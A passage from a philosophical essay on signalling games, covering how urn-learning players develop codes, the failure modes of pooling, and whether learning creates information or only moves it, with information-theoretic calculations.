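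Learning fails less often when there are more signals than states. In a separate set of 200 runs with three equally likely states, Barrett found that the failure rate fell from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent when he gave the players a fourth signal, and to zero with a fifth. An extra signal may cover a state that would otherwise share one, though it also leads to more synonyms. But Hu and colleagues' theorem implies that failure still has a positive probability, however many signals there are.

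### Why forgetting helps

A bad code persists in the urn model because the players never lose the balls they added while it was half working. Barrett tried a rule that removes one ball of the kind just drawn whenever a play fails, but always leaves at least one of each kind. In the four-state game, this raised the proportion of successful runs from 78.1 to 99.2 per cent. Under this rule, the players can't build up a large stock of balls for an ambiguous signal, because it fails about half the time, so they keep trying alternatives.

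The penalty for failure has to suit the game. With eight states, players who added one ball for a success and removed one for a failure reached the top band of success rates in only 18.5 per cent of runs, compared with 40.6 per cent without a penalty. Players lose seven rounds out of eight at first, so the penalties cancel most of what they learn. When Barrett doubled the reward and kept the penalty at one ball, 88.8 per cent of runs reached the top band.

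Players can also forget at random. In another of Barrett's models, the number of balls of each type is multiplied after each round by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. All 100 runs approached perfect success with three, four and eight states. Random errors in the signals alone did not help. The disturbance has to grow with the contents of the urns, or it soon becomes too small to move the players out of partial pooling. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes a similar effect in models where children learn signals from their parents. The population stays in partial pooling less often when the children make more errors.

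Too much forgetting lowers the success rate, as Barrett and Zollman found in a game whose three states had probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. They used a learning rule that psychologists had fitted to human behaviour, in which old rewards gradually lose their weight. When players discounted past rewards by 0.1 per cent at a time, 36.4 per cent of 1,000 runs ended with a success rate below 93 per cent. At 1 per cent, none did, and the average success rate was 98.6 per cent. At 30 per cent, again no run ended below 93 per cent, but the average fell to 93.7 per cent because the players kept forgetting parts of a good code.

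The most forgetful rule Barrett and Zollman studied is win-stay/lose-randomise. A player repeats whatever worked last time in the same state or after the same signal, and chooses at random after a failure. They prove that such players reach a signalling system with probability 1 whenever the numbers of states, signals and acts are equal, however probable each state is.

The proof shows that there is always a way out of a bad code:

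1. If two states share a signal, the receiver must be giving the wrong response in at least one of them. When that state occurs, the players fail, and the sender may happen to switch to a signal she isn't using for any state.
2. Once every state has its own signal, each remaining failure gives the receiver a chance to pick the right act for that signal while the sender happens to keep hers.
3. Once the players have a signalling system they never fail, so they never change.

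The number of possible codes is finite, and from each of them the players have some chance of reaching a signalling system, so they eventually reach one. Their signals then rule out some states completely. Skyrms's strict definition of propositional content requires this, but urn learning never achieves it in a finite time.

Win-stay/lose-randomise needs its randomness to work. Barrett and Zollman note that if players in the two-state game always switch after a failure, they repeat the same inefficient strategies forever unless they happen to start with a signalling system. The rule's weakness is that it treats every failure as a reason to change. One misheard signal can make both players abandon a perfect code, and the resulting failures may lead them further away from it.

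A player who waits for several failures before changing is less vulnerable. Experiments in *How signaling conventions are established* (2021) suggest that people learn in roughly this way, by a rule called win-stay/lose-shift with inertia. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), the rule is much faster than urn learning, reaches signalling systems more reliably, and is nearly as stable. The dissertation *Generalizing Lewis Signaling Games* proves that the rule leads to a signalling system with probability 1 for every level of inertia and size of game, with one exception.

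### Recent work on avoiding pooling

Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, keeps the urns but changes how players use them. The sender has one urn for each signal, filled with balls that represent states. She goes through the urns in a fixed order, drawing a ball from each until one matches the state she sees, and then sends that urn's signal. If none matches, she stays silent. The receiver goes through his acts in the same way.

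This makes two states less likely to share a signal. Once the urn for A is full of balls for state 1, a sender who sees state 2 will rarely draw a ball for state 2 from it, so she moves on to B. In the ordinary model, the urn for state 2 contains no record of how she uses A in state 1.

Shearer simulated a five-state game in which the probabilities of the states ranged from about 0.01 to 0.32. After ten million rounds, 99.1 per cent of 10,000 runs had a success rate above 99.9 per cent. He also says that his players reach a signalling system with probability 1 in every game with equal numbers of states and signals. The theorems in his appendix are weaker. They show only that if the players' choices settle down, they settle on a signalling system.

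His players also start with the fixed order, which Skyrms's players lack. It makes the signals different from one another before they mean anything, and it influences the resulting code. In the five-state simulation, the first signal ended up paired with the most common state in 47.5 per cent of runs, compared with the 20 per cent expected from an arbitrary choice.

In some games, pooling is an equilibrium no matter how well the players learn. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) tests methods that improve a strategy in small steps, including in games based on Michael Spence's model of job applicants who signal their ability to employers. Some of these games have both a pooling equilibrium and a separating equilibrium. The experiments measure whether players approach the game's set of equilibria, so a method can converge reliably without producing an informative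 signal.

### What is left of the general claim

When states are equally likely, these results strengthen the claim that learning can create information, because urn players who miss a signalling system still end up with informative signals. But the failures mean we can't infer that creatures will come to communicate well just because they learn by trial and error. In the same game with state probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, Barrett's urn players failed every time, but Barrett and Zollman's moderately forgetful players developed a nearly perfect code. To explain why a particular group has a good code, we therefore need to know how its members learn and how often they face each state, as well as that they gain by coordinating.

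## Is the information created or only moved?

Even a perfect code may only pass on information that somebody already had. The sender sees the state before she signals. Kim Sterelny (2012), reviewing *Signals* in *A glass half-full*, calls her the "informed agent" and notes that she can't act profitably on her information herself. The payoffs also determine in advance which act is right in each state. One could therefore argue that learning only moves information about the state from the sender to the receiver, and information about the right acts from the payoffs into the players' habits. Learning also determines which of two equally good codes the players use, but a coin toss could have done that, and the result of the toss carries no information about the world.

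### An account for the two-state game

"Information" can refer to several things, and we need to separate them to assess this objection. The table gives the value of each for urn players in the two-state game, before the first round and after they reach a signalling system.

| | Before learning | After learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's information about the state | 1 bit | 1 bit | She sees the state |
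| Signal's information about the state | 0 bits | 1 bit | Changes in the sender's urns |
| Act's information about the state | 0 bits | 1 bit | Changes in both players' urns |
| Success rate | ½ | 1 | Rewards for matching |
| Choice between the two codes | Open | Settled (1 bit) | Random draws |

The first row supports the objection. The sender gets 1 bit from looking at the state in every round, and learning never increases it.

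The second row is harder to explain as a transfer. Before learning, the sender knows the state, but her signal carries no information about it. Mutual information measures how far two things depend on each other, so neither has it alone. At the start, states and signals both existed but varied independently, so there was no dependence between them for the sender to pass on.

The act's information about the state doesn't guarantee success, because the acts of a receiver who always chooses wrongly also carry 1 bit. The rewards favor the right acts, because only successes change the urns.

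We can also calculate how much of the final code the rewards determine. Drawing one ball from each of the four urns at the start would give one of 16 equally likely pairs of strategies, so specifying a pair takes 4 bits. Only two of the 16 pairs are signalling systems. The rewards narrow the possibilities from 16 to two, which accounts for 3 bits, and chance supplies the last one. Chance supplies a full bit only because the two codes are equally likely, as Argiento and colleagues found. If a head start gave one code a 90 per cent chance, the choice between them would supply only 0.47 bits on average.

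These 4 bits concern the players' habits, which they need to settle only once, but information about the state is new in every round. Over a thousand rounds with an established code, the signals carry a thousand bits about the states, all of which depend on the sender continuing to observe the state each round.

### A limit that applies in every round

Information theory supports part of the objection. Martínez points out that a signalling game has the same structure as the theory's standard model, in which an encoder turns the output of a source into a signal and a decoder acts on the signal. The data-processing inequality, a theorem about such systems, implies that for any fixed strategies, the act cannot carry more information about the state than the signal does.

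The receiver sees only the signal. Anyone who already knows the signal therefore learns nothing more about the state by also seeing the act. It follows that

I(state; signal) = I(state; act) + I(state; signal | act),

where I stands for mutual information. The last term is what somebody who has seen the act could still learn about the state from the signal. It can't be negative, so the act's information can equal the signal's but never exceed it. The inequality would not apply if the receiver could also glimpse the state for himself.

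The next table gives both quantities at several stages of learning. In the fourth row, 90 per cent of the balls in every urn fit the code.

| Stage | Signal's information about the state | Act's information about the state | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| After the first win | 0.02 bits | 0.0006 bits | 0.51 |
| After the best possible second win | 0.08 bits | 0.009 bits | 0.56 |
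| 90 per cent of balls fit the code | 0.53 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.82 |
| Signalling system | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

The inequality holds in every row. Early on, the act carries much less information than the signal, because the sender's and receiver's habits are still weak and each loses some of the information. But the inequality compares the two quantities for one pair of strategies, so the act in a later row can carry more information than the signal did in an earlier row, once the players have changed their strategies.

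Each state depends on a new coin toss, so the urns, which store the effects of past rounds, contain no information about the present state. The extra information therefore can't come from them. Someone who inspected every ball after a million rounds, without seeing the latest state, signal or act, would still have to give each state a probability of ½. They would learn only how to interpret the next signal.

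The same reasoning limits the sender. Suppose she misperceives the state one time in ten. Her signals can carry no more than 0.53 bits about it, and the players can succeed at most 90 per cent of the time, however long they practise. Skyrms also studies chains, in which a middle player receives one signal and sends another. The middle player may translate the first signal into a different code, but she can't restore information that it has lost.

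The objection that information is only moved is right about any single round, since whatever the receiver's act reveals about the state came through the sender's observation. But this describes a channel that already works. Godfrey-Smith observes that Shannon took the roles of sender and receiver for granted and studied the channels between them, while Lewis took the possibility of a channel for granted and asked how agents could come to occupy the roles. Skyrms's claim about learning addresses Lewis's question.

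### What if the rewards were random?

If learning creates the link between signal and state, we can ask how much the rewards contribute to it. A natural control is to keep the urns but make the rewards independent of whether the act matched the state. After each round, a coin toss decides whether both players add a ball of the kind they drew.

Whether the sender adds a ball now has nothing to do with which ball she drew, so each of her urns is a Pólya urn. Each starts with one A ball and one B ball. After one addition, an urn is equally likely to hold one or two A balls, and after two additions, one, two or three. The pattern continues, so in the long run the share of A balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The urns for the two states settle independently.

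Let p be the final share of A balls in the urn for state 1, and q the final share in the urn for state 2. The signal's mutual information with the state is

h((p + q)/2) − ½[h(p) + h(q)],

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x). This function gives the uncertainty, in bits, about which signal the sender will use if she uses A with probability x. The first term is the uncertainty for someone who doesn't know the state, and the second is the average uncertainty for someone who does.

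To find the average information, we average each term over all the values that p and q might take:

1. The average of h(p) is the area under the curve h between 0 and 1, which is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.721 bits. Here ln is the natural logarithm. The average of h(q) is the same.
2. The midpoint m = (p + q)/2 is more likely to be near ½ than near 0 or 1. Its probability density is 4m below ½ and 4(1 − m) above it. Averaging h(m) with these weights gives 5/(6 ln 2) − ⅓, or about 0.869 bits.
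3. The difference is (1/ln 2 − 1)/3, or about 0.148 bits.

Players who receive rewards at random start with signals that carry no information about the state and end up, on average, with signals that carry about 0.15 bits.

Their expected success rate doesn't improve at all. The receiver's urns are also Pólya urns, and they settle independently of the sender's. If a and b are his final chances of doing act 1 after A and after B, the chance of winning is

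½ + ½(p − q)(a − b).

The differences p − q and a − b are independent and as likely to be negative as positive, so their product averages zero and the expected success rate stays at ½. Individual pairs of players end up 5.6 percentage points from ½ on average, half above and half below. By contrast, Hu and colleagues prove that the expected payoff tends to rise when the rewards are real.

Suppose the sender ends up using A 80 per cent of the time in state 1 and 30 per cent of the time in state 2. Her signals carry 0.19 bits. If the receiver does act 1 after 40 per cent of A signals and 70 per cent of B signals, the pair succeeds in only 42.5 per cent of rounds, which is worse than guessing.

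The information is still real, because an eavesdropper who knew this sender's habits could guess state 1 after A and state 2 after B and be right 75 per cent of the time. Such an eavesdropper would be right two-thirds of the time on average across all the senders that random rewards might produce, while the receivers would be right half the time.

Chance can create information because information is zero only when the sender uses signal A exactly as often in one state as in the other. Random changes to her urns almost always upset that balance, and because mutual information is never negative, any change from zero is an increase. A signal therefore needs very little to count as informative by Skyrms's measure. As Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao point out in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, a signal can have informational content in his sense even if nobody uses it to coordinate successfully.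 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) describes information based on correlation as so common that almost any physical system carries a large amount of it.

The first ball that the sender adds has the same effect on her urns whether or not the players earned it, and the signals then carry about 0.02 bits. An early rise in information above zero therefore doesn't show that the players have learned anything about the game. We would also need to see the success rate rise, or the signals approach 1 bit as reliably as they do with real rewards.

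Calcott and colleagues argue that evolution can create information only if some signals affect what the receiver does. This is plausible for selection, which needs differences in success, but the random case shows that chance can create information even when no signal affects what the receiver does.

### Can learners outdo their rewards?

The other half of the objection is that the rewards already contain whatever the players learn about the right acts. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, defends a general principle of this kind about evolution and learning, but does not discuss Skyrms. He compares natural selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that creates order in a gas by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. The environment likewise sorts genotypes, letting some multiply and eliminating others. Krakauer argues that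 the sorted material can't become more complex than the process that sorts it, so genomes can't contain more information about their environment than the selection pressures do.

Krakauer starts with N equally common genotypes, one of which is best suited to the environment. The replicator dynamics eventually leave only that one, and by his measure the population has then gathered log₂ N bits of information about what the environment favours. With 16 genotypes, this is 4 bits, and the other 15 genotypes have been eliminated. Learning is less wasteful because it eliminates unsuccessful behaviours instead of organisms. But Krakauer shows that a simple form of reinforcement follows the replicator equation on average, and he concludes that it has the same limit: "what is learnt cannot exceed the complexity of the reward signal".

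We can test this on the two-state game by making the reward rule uncertain. Suppose a coin toss before the first round decides whether the players are rewarded when the act's number matches the state's or when it differs. The rule then contains 1 bit of information. Under either rule, each player is equally likely to end up with either code, so neither player's code alone reveals anything about the rule. But someone who knew both codes could work out which act the players perform in each state, and therefore which rule they learned under. Together, the two codes contain exactly 1 bit about the rule, the most that Krakauer's principle allows.

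His principle is hard to dispute on this reading, because the mutual information between two things can't exceed the uncertainty about either of them. It also fits the case of random rewards, where the rewards contain no information about which acts are right and the players learn nothing about which acts are right.

But the principle does not limit the quantity in Skyrms's claim, which is the information a signal carries about the present state. Krakauer is concerned with the information the players' habits carry about the reward rule. When rewards are random, the habits carry no information about the rule, but the signals still come to carry an average of 0.15 bits about the state.

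The choice of code is a more awkward case for Krakauer. Suppose selection starts from a nearly even mixture of 16 types of signaller and leaves only one. By his formula, the population has gathered 4 bits. But the payoffs favour two of the types equally, so they account for only 3 bits. The fourth bit depends on which of those two happened to start ahead. Krakauer counts it as information about the environment because he assumes a single best genotype.

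Krakauer suggests a possible answer when he discusses learning by imitation, where he says the sorting process depends on how common each strategy is and is spread over the population of learners. Signallers are part of each other's environment in the same way. At the start of the urn game, a sender who sees state 1 wins half the time with either signal. Once the players have settled on A for state 1, she always wins with A in that state and never with B. The rules of the game haven't changed, but the receiver's habits have, so the sender's rewards now depend on which signal she sends.

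The payoffs therefore determine the right act in advance, as the objection claims, but a signal becomes right only when the players adapt to each other.

Krakauer sees a more general process of this kind in niche construction, where organisms alter their surroundings and so change the selection pressures on themselves. A bird's nest, for example, might favour some new trait in the bird, which might then favour a more elaborate nest. He thinks this could allow complexity to keep growing, although he calls the idea speculative. So even on his account, a limit set by the rewards doesn't imply that the rewards contained all the information from the beginning.

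### Skyrms's reply

Skyrms grants much of the objection when he says that the world is full of information and that biology is special because adaptive dynamics drive the transfer of information.

This is consistent with his claim that evolution can create information if the two statements refer to different things. In a finished signalling system, each round transfers information about the state from the sender to the receiver. Selection or learning created the dependence between state and signal that makes this transfer possible. The abstract of *The flow of information in signaling games* claims only that signals "acquire" informational content, which could be true even if all of that content came from somewhere else.

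"Moving" is also a misleading word for what happens in a round, because the sender still knows the state after she has signalled it. Mutual information has no direction either. If a signal carries 1 bit about the state, then the state carries 1 bit about the signal, so the measure shows only that the two are statistically dependent. To say that information travelled from one to the other, we have to add that the sender looked at the state and then chose the signal.

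If somebody emptied the urns of two successful players and put back one ball of each kind, the signals would again carry 0 bits about the state, and the players would succeed only half the time. They would have to learn a code again, and it might be the opposite one. Yet the sender would see the state as well as before, and the payoffs would be the same. If learning had only moved information already contained in what the sender sees and in the payoffs, resetting the urns should destroy none of it.

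A process can be certain to produce something that didn't exist when it began, so the code can be new even though the theorem guarantees with probability 1 that one will appear. That guarantee depends heavily on the starting conditions, which include a sender who can already tell the two states apart and a receiver who already chooses his act by looking at her signal.

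## What must exist before learning can start?

According to *Communication and Representation* (2020), Lewis seemed to build a great deal into his model to get quite limited results. Skyrms dropped Lewis's assumptions about rationality and beliefs, but he still has to supply five things before learning can start: a sender who can tell the states apart, a receiver who attends to the signal, a fixed stock of signals and acts, a reward both players share, and a setting that repeats. If any of these already contains the signals' meaning, learning doesn't create that meaning.

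### Meaning or only structure?

None of the five conditions determines what A means, because each stays the same if we swap A and B. But the players could still bring some other kind of meaning to the game.

The sender is the hardest case for Skyrms. She turns to one urn whenever state 1 occurs and to the other whenever state 2 occurs. By his definition, her turning to the first urn has the content vector ⟨1, −∞⟩, and therefore the propositional content "state 1", before she has learned anything. Skyrms could reply that this kind of content is very easy to have, since a bacterium's receptor has just as much if it changes shape whenever a certain chemical is present. But anyone who grants content to a signal that has merely come to correlate with a state should also grant it to the receptor's shape, and so has to concede that the sender's own response already had content when learning gave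 some to the public signal.

The receiver starts with less. He must be able to tell A from B, but at first he has no tendency to respond to them differently. However, the model specifies where he looks. In *Sifting the Signal from the Noise*, Herrmann and VanDrunen (2022) point out that the usual learning rules treat certain features as signals before those features mean anything.

The stock of signals and acts seems purely structural. Zubek and colleagues criticize most models for treating meaning as a mapping between tokens and things. If meaning is such a mapping, the modeller supplies both the tokens and the things, and learning only connects them.

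The reward determines the right act for each state but not which signal to use for it. Matthew Spike and colleagues, in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, treat each matched pair of a state and an act as equivalent to a "meaning" in other models of communication. On that reading, the two-state game has two meanings before learning starts, and the players only have to assign signals to them.

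This doesn't work as well for games with too few signals. Skyrms reports simulations with three states, three acts and two signals, in which the players always ended up using one signal for a single state and the other for the remaining two. The payoffs don't favour any particular grouping, so the modeller had not listed a content such as "state 2 or state 3" in advance.

Learning depends on repetition, although repetition brings in no meaning. The same states must keep recurring, and the same acts must keep succeeding. *Signaling in an Unknown World* relaxes the first condition by letting the players discover new states while they invent and forget signals. In an earlier model by Alexander, communication could not easily emerge and last if new states kept appearing at a constant rate. In the newer model, they appear more and more slowly. The outcome also depends on who interacts with whom.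 When Spike and colleagues placed their simulated agents on a sparse grid, the population often settled on several local codes instead of one.

### Inventing the signals

In the draft of *Signals*, Skyrms calls signalling games "open structures capable of change" and says a theory should explain the invention of the first signals. *Inventing new signals* (Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell 2012) models this invention. The sender's urns contain a special ball, usually described as black, and she makes up a new signal whenever she draws it.

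Barrett and Skyrms (2015), in *Self-Assembling Games*, use several versions of this rule. Here is one of them, applied to the two-state game:

1. Each of the sender's urns starts with a single black ball, and the receiver has no urns.
2. If the sender draws a black ball, she puts it back and sends a signal that nobody has used before. The receiver sets up an urn for it with one ball for each act, and draws from that.
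3. If they lose, they forget the new signal. If they win, the sender puts one ball for it in each of her urns, and the receiver keeps his new urn.
4. If the sender draws a ball for an existing signal, the round works as in the ordinary game.

The table follows one possible run, leaving out the rounds the players lose.

| Winning round | Urn for state 1 | Urn for state 2 | Receiver's urns | Chance that the next signal is new | Mutual information |
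|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Black | Black | None | 1 | 0 bits |
| State 1, new signal A, act 1 | Black, A | Black, A | A: 1, 2 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| State 1, signal A, act 1 | Black, A, A | Black, A | A: 1, 1, 2 | 5/12 | 0.02 bits |
| State 2, new signal B, act 2 | Black, A, A, B | Black, A, B | A: 1, 1, 2; B: 1, 2 | 7/24 | 0.02 bits |

After its first success, A is available but carries no information, because the sender is equally likely to use it in either state. The second success makes A more common in state 1 and raises the probability of that state given A to 4/7. It also makes new signals informative, because the sender now draws the black ball with probability 1/3 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2. A new signal therefore raises the probability of state 2 to 3/5. The receiver can't use this information, because his urn for any new signal starts with each act equally likely.

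The arrival of B does not change the mutual information. In this run, invention supplies new signals, and reinforcement has to make them informative.

The chance of invention falls as the urns fill but never reaches zero. Each round adds at most one ball to any urn, so after n rounds the sender draws a black ball with probability at least 1/(n + 1). If the urns start with ordinary balls and no black ones, this is the ordinary urn model. Alexander and colleagues report that invention helps players avoid full and partial pooling. This makes sense because a new signal has no established use, so the receiver is free to learn a response to it.

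The model explains how the number of signals can grow from nothing, but it assumes that the sender can always produce something new and that the receiver notices it, takes it as a signal and recognises it next time. No two cries are exactly alike, so recognising a signal means treating slightly different cries as the same one. *Discretisation and continuity* may explain part of what the model assumes. It describes simulated agents whose signals vary continuously along a line, with some noise in transmission. When the meanings they need to convey fall into clusters, distinct symbols form to match those clusters.

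### Where do senders and receivers come from?

Barrett and Skyrms ask how separate decisions come to form a game. They count any behaviour that rewards can strengthen as a decision, whether or not it involves thought. For example, an animal may bare its teeth simply because it is about to bite. Others learn to back off when they see this, and if that saves the first animal a fight, it may start baring its teeth as a threat. Biologists call this process ritualisation.

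Signalling can begin with only one side learning. In what Barrett and Skyrms call a cue-reading game, the sender's behaviour is fixed and the receiver learns to exploit it. In a sensory-manipulation game, the receiver's behaviour is fixed and the sender learns. Females across one group of related frog species share preferences for certain call features, such as low-frequency "chucks", and males of different species seem to have evolved calls that exploit different preferences.

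Learning to read cues is much easier than developing a code together. If A always occurs in state 1 and never in state 2, then act 1 always succeeds after A and act 2 always fails. After k successes, the receiver's urn for A holds k + 1 balls for the right act and still one for the wrong act, so he can't settle on a bad code.

Ritualisation can explain how two animals become sender and receiver, but for this to work, the cue must already carry 1 bit of information about the state. If ritualisation starts from an informative cue, it supports the claim that learning creates information less strongly than the urn model does.

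Barrett and Skyrms then ask how small games might combine into larger ones. In one example, two senders each see a 0 or a 1, and a receiver gets a signal from both. He should do act 0 if both saw a 1, and act 1 otherwise. Logicians call this function "nand", short for "not and". After a million rounds of urn learning, half of 1,000 runs had a cumulative success rate above 95 per cent. About 23 per cent of runs had still not learned the function after ten million rounds. In those runs, the receiver always did act 1, which is right three times out of four.

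Once the players have learned nand, they can use it for new stimuli without starting again. Each sender gets a "translation urn" for each new stimulus, and the ball she draws from it determines which of her old urns she draws from next. Only the translation urns change. After 100,000 rounds, the players did about as well as the original players had after a million. They can also learn "or" this way. It gives 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the senders only have to learn to treat a new 0 as an old 1 and a new 1 as an old 0.

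Barrett and Skyrms call this template transfer. In *Using Logic to Evolve More Logic* (2019), LaCroix points out that template transfer isn't meant to show how such abilities first arise, and he tries to build them from simpler operations on a single input.

The same kind of urn can connect one game to another. Livingstone and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to choose between two sides of a screen, where symbols stood for amounts of a liquid reward. On one side, the monkeys had to add two symbols. They took about 50 days to reach a stable level with one set of symbols, but only 10 with a second. In Barrett and Skyrms's model of this task, one game learns to add, another learns to compare, and translation urns learn to connect the output of the first to the input of the second. The combined system compared the two sides correctly about 94 per cent of the time.

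The model derives a larger game from smaller ones, but it does not derive the connections between them. Barrett and Skyrms say they "simply stipulated" which stimuli each part responds to.

### Learning where to look

VanDrunen and Herrmann illustrate the remaining problem with a sender who waves a red flag. Her signal might be the colour, the flag itself, the way she waves it or where she is standing. In their attention game, the receiver has an extra urn, with a ball for each feature he might look at. He draws from it to decide where to look, and then draws an act from the urn for whatever he sees there. After a win, he adds a ball to each urn he drew from.

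A receiver can learn which cue to attend to. Suppose the receiver in the two-state game can look either at the sender's lantern or at the weather, which is unrelated to the state. If he looks at the weather, he wins half the time, whatever he has learned to do in response. Looking at the lantern is no better at first, but after one win with it, his chance of winning when he looks at it is 37/72, and this can rise towards 1 as the code improves. He then wins more often when he looks at the lantern, and each win makes him more likely to look there again.

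While the receiver is looking at the weather instead of the signal, the sender's choice of signal does not affect whether she wins, so her urns change as they would with random rewards. Herrmann and VanDrunen nevertheless find that simple reinforcement learners can learn which feature is the signal while still learning to use it.

In *Self-Assembling Games and the Evolution of Salience*, Barrett (2020) applies this idea to how games form. His agents come to attend to whichever sources of information lead to success, and they develop meaningful signals at the same time. He argues that this process can also join simple games into complex ones, which would explain some of the wiring that he and Skyrms had stipulated.

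In the attention game, the receiver still starts with a list of features to choose from and a way to tell apart the values of each feature. In the game's simplest form, the sender also still starts with an urn assigned to each state.

### What different models have in common

Another approach is to compare models with different assumptions and look for what they all need. Spike and colleagues rebuilt four models within one urn framework, usually with ten agents, five meanings and five signals. One was Skyrms's reinforcement model, and another was the "naming game", in which agents point to show what they meant or understood. In the other two, learners only observe which signals others use for which meanings. None of the basic versions reliably produced a perfect code. Spike and colleagues conclude that doing so requires a way to create and pass on referential information, a bias against ambiguity,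 and some loss of information.

Agents who exchange only signals cannot agree on what the signals mean, because they can observe each other's signals but not the meanings attached to them. They also need referential information, which is information about what a signal was for. In the naming game, the agents provide it by pointing. In Skyrms's model, the environment provides it through a reward, which shows both players that the act matched the state.

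*Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) objects that agents who can give feedback about success must already be able to communicate what they meant or understood. This is a serious problem for models in which a partner gives the feedback, but less serious for Skyrms, because the reward need not be a message. If one hunter whistles, the other goes left, and they catch a deer, then both eat, and neither has to tell the other that the whistle worked. The paper's alternative model uses no measure of success, but it assumes that agents behave predictably and that shared intentionality has already aligned their psychological states. That seems to require more at the outset than a shared reward does.

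In reinforcement learning, the bias against ambiguity comes from the rewards, because a signal with several meanings fails more often and so gains fewer balls. Observational learners need an extra rule, such as deleting an old pairing when they see the same signal used for something else. When Spike and colleagues removed such rules from one of the observational models, that model never produced a perfect code.

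The case for information loss is weaker than it looks. Spike and colleagues argue that the players' early habits are random and have to fade. They report that none of 10,000 runs of pure reinforcement produced a perfect code, whereas runs reliably did so when each agent could store only 35 items. But without a memory limit these agents, like Skyrms's, never lose a ball, so they always have some chance of making a mistake and could not have produced a perfect code in any number of rounds. Stronger evidence is that few populations without a memory limit met even a looser standard, such as 95 per cent accuracy.

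Argiento and colleagues' theorem also shows that two players in the two-state game approach a perfect code without losing any information. Signals can therefore become informative without such loss, although it helps players in larger games and groups reach a good code reliably.

### Does the regress end?

A critic can ask of each new model where the black ball, the translation urns or the list of features came from. Quine's regress always led back to language, which was the thing to be explained. These models instead leave unexplained a set of abilities, such as making a new noise, telling one noise from another and repeating what has worked. Biologists could explain these abilities without mentioning what any signal means, so the regress continues but is no longer about the meaning of signals.

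If the sender's response to the state counts as content, it is a partial exception. Barrett and Skyrms suggest that an agent could acquire such responses in a cue-reading game of her own, with nature in place of the sender. But she would still have to respond differently to different cues before she could learn from them. If we keep asking where each earlier response came from, we eventually reach something like a molecule that changes shape in light. Whether its shape is about the light depends on what we require of content. If a reliable correlation is enough, there was content before anything learned, and Skyrms has explained only how signals acquire it.

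These models offer "how-possibly" explanations. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, we fall back on these when we can't easily discover how a capacity actually evolved, and look instead for conditions that would have been sufficient. Finding such conditions is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, such as the claim that conventions of meaning always require an earlier language. It does not show that the conditions were necessary, or that any species met them. Spike and colleagues similarly stress that several mechanisms lead to the same result, so good evidence for one is not evidence that it is the only one.

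A how-possibly model can also weaken an argument about what actually happened. The monkeys made quick progress with the second set of symbols, and Livingstone and colleagues inferred that the animals were calculating and had not just memorised combinations. Barrett and Skyrms reply that monkeys who had memorised the combinations for the first set could have learned to translate the new symbols into the old ones, which would also have been faster than starting again. They don't claim to know what the monkeys were doing, but if their reply is right, faster learning alone can't show that the monkeys were adding.

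## Does the information a signal carries explain what the receiver does?

In the two-state game, the receiver sees only the signal, so any correlation between signals and acts comes from how he responds. But in a network with several channels, a signal can carry full information about an act without affecting it. Calcott and colleagues use such networks to argue that Skyrms often talks about the flow of information but measures only correlation. Skyrms describes information as passing from sender to receiver and along chains of players, and says that removing a player can interrupt it. However, his measure for a whole channel, mutual information, is the same in both directions.

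### A copy that nobody receives

Calcott and colleagues put the signalling game inside a single organism. One part of the organism detects whether a cue in the environment is on or off and sends a signal, also on or off, along a channel called S1. Another part receives the signal and turns a behaviour on or off. As a by-product, the sender always sends the same signal along a second channel, S2, which doesn't lead anywhere.

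Suppose the cue is on 20 per cent of the time and each part simply copies what it detects. The signals and the behaviour are then also on 20 per cent of the time. S1 carries

0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits

about the behaviour. S2 always matches S1, so it carries 0.72 bits too. We can't identify the idle channel by asking what each adds to the other, because once we know either signal, the other adds nothing.

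Calcott and colleagues think that treating the channels alike, as the measure does, is right for some purposes. A predator that could detect S2 would learn as much from it about the organism's next move as from S1. A copy can also be useful to the organism itself. Many animals send a copy of their neural commands for movement to their sensory systems, which can help them tell whether they bumped into something or it bumped into them. But S2 doesn't help explain why this organism behaves differently in the two environments.

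### Observing a signal and setting it

Calcott and colleagues imagine a choirboy who removes a lantern from the steeple and so changes Revere's warning. If the sexton had also lit matching lanterns in the cellar, anyone who saw them could have predicted the warning, but the choirboy could not have changed it by moving them.

When we observe a signal, we also learn about its causes. If we see that S2 is on, we know the cue is on, and the cue turns on the behaviour through S1. But if we set S2 ourselves, it no longer depends on the cue, so it can be connected to the behaviour only through its own effects.

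To measure those effects, Calcott and colleagues adapt work on how specific a cause is. The philosopher James Woodward compares a radio's tuning dial with its on/off switch. Both affect what we hear, but the dial gives finer control because each position selects a different station. For signals, the calculation has four steps:

1. Hold the state of the world fixed.
2. Set the signal at random, using each value as often as it normally occurs but ignoring the state.
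3. Work out how many bits the chosen setting provides about the act.
4. Repeat this for every state and average the results, weighting each by the probability of the state.

They call the result average control:

Σ P(state) × Σ P(signal) × Σ P(act | state, signal set) × log₂ [P(act | state, signal set) / P(act | state)]

The sums run over states, signals and acts, in that order. P(act | state) is the overall probability of the act in that state when we set the signal at random.

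Suppose the cue is off and we set S1. The behaviour is now on 20 per cent of the time, because we turn S1 on that often. Turning S1 on raises the probability of the behaviour from 0.2 to 1, a ratio of 5, which gives 2.32 bits. Turning S1 off raises the probability of no behaviour from 0.8 to 1, which gives 0.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72 bits, and the result is the same when the cue is on. S1 therefore has 0.72 bits of control. (Calcott and colleagues print 0.8 instead of 0.2 as the starting probability of the behaviour, but their total is correct.)

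S2 has no control over the behaviour. If the cue is off, the behaviour stays off however we set S2, so every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0. The ratios and logarithms are the same if the cue is on.

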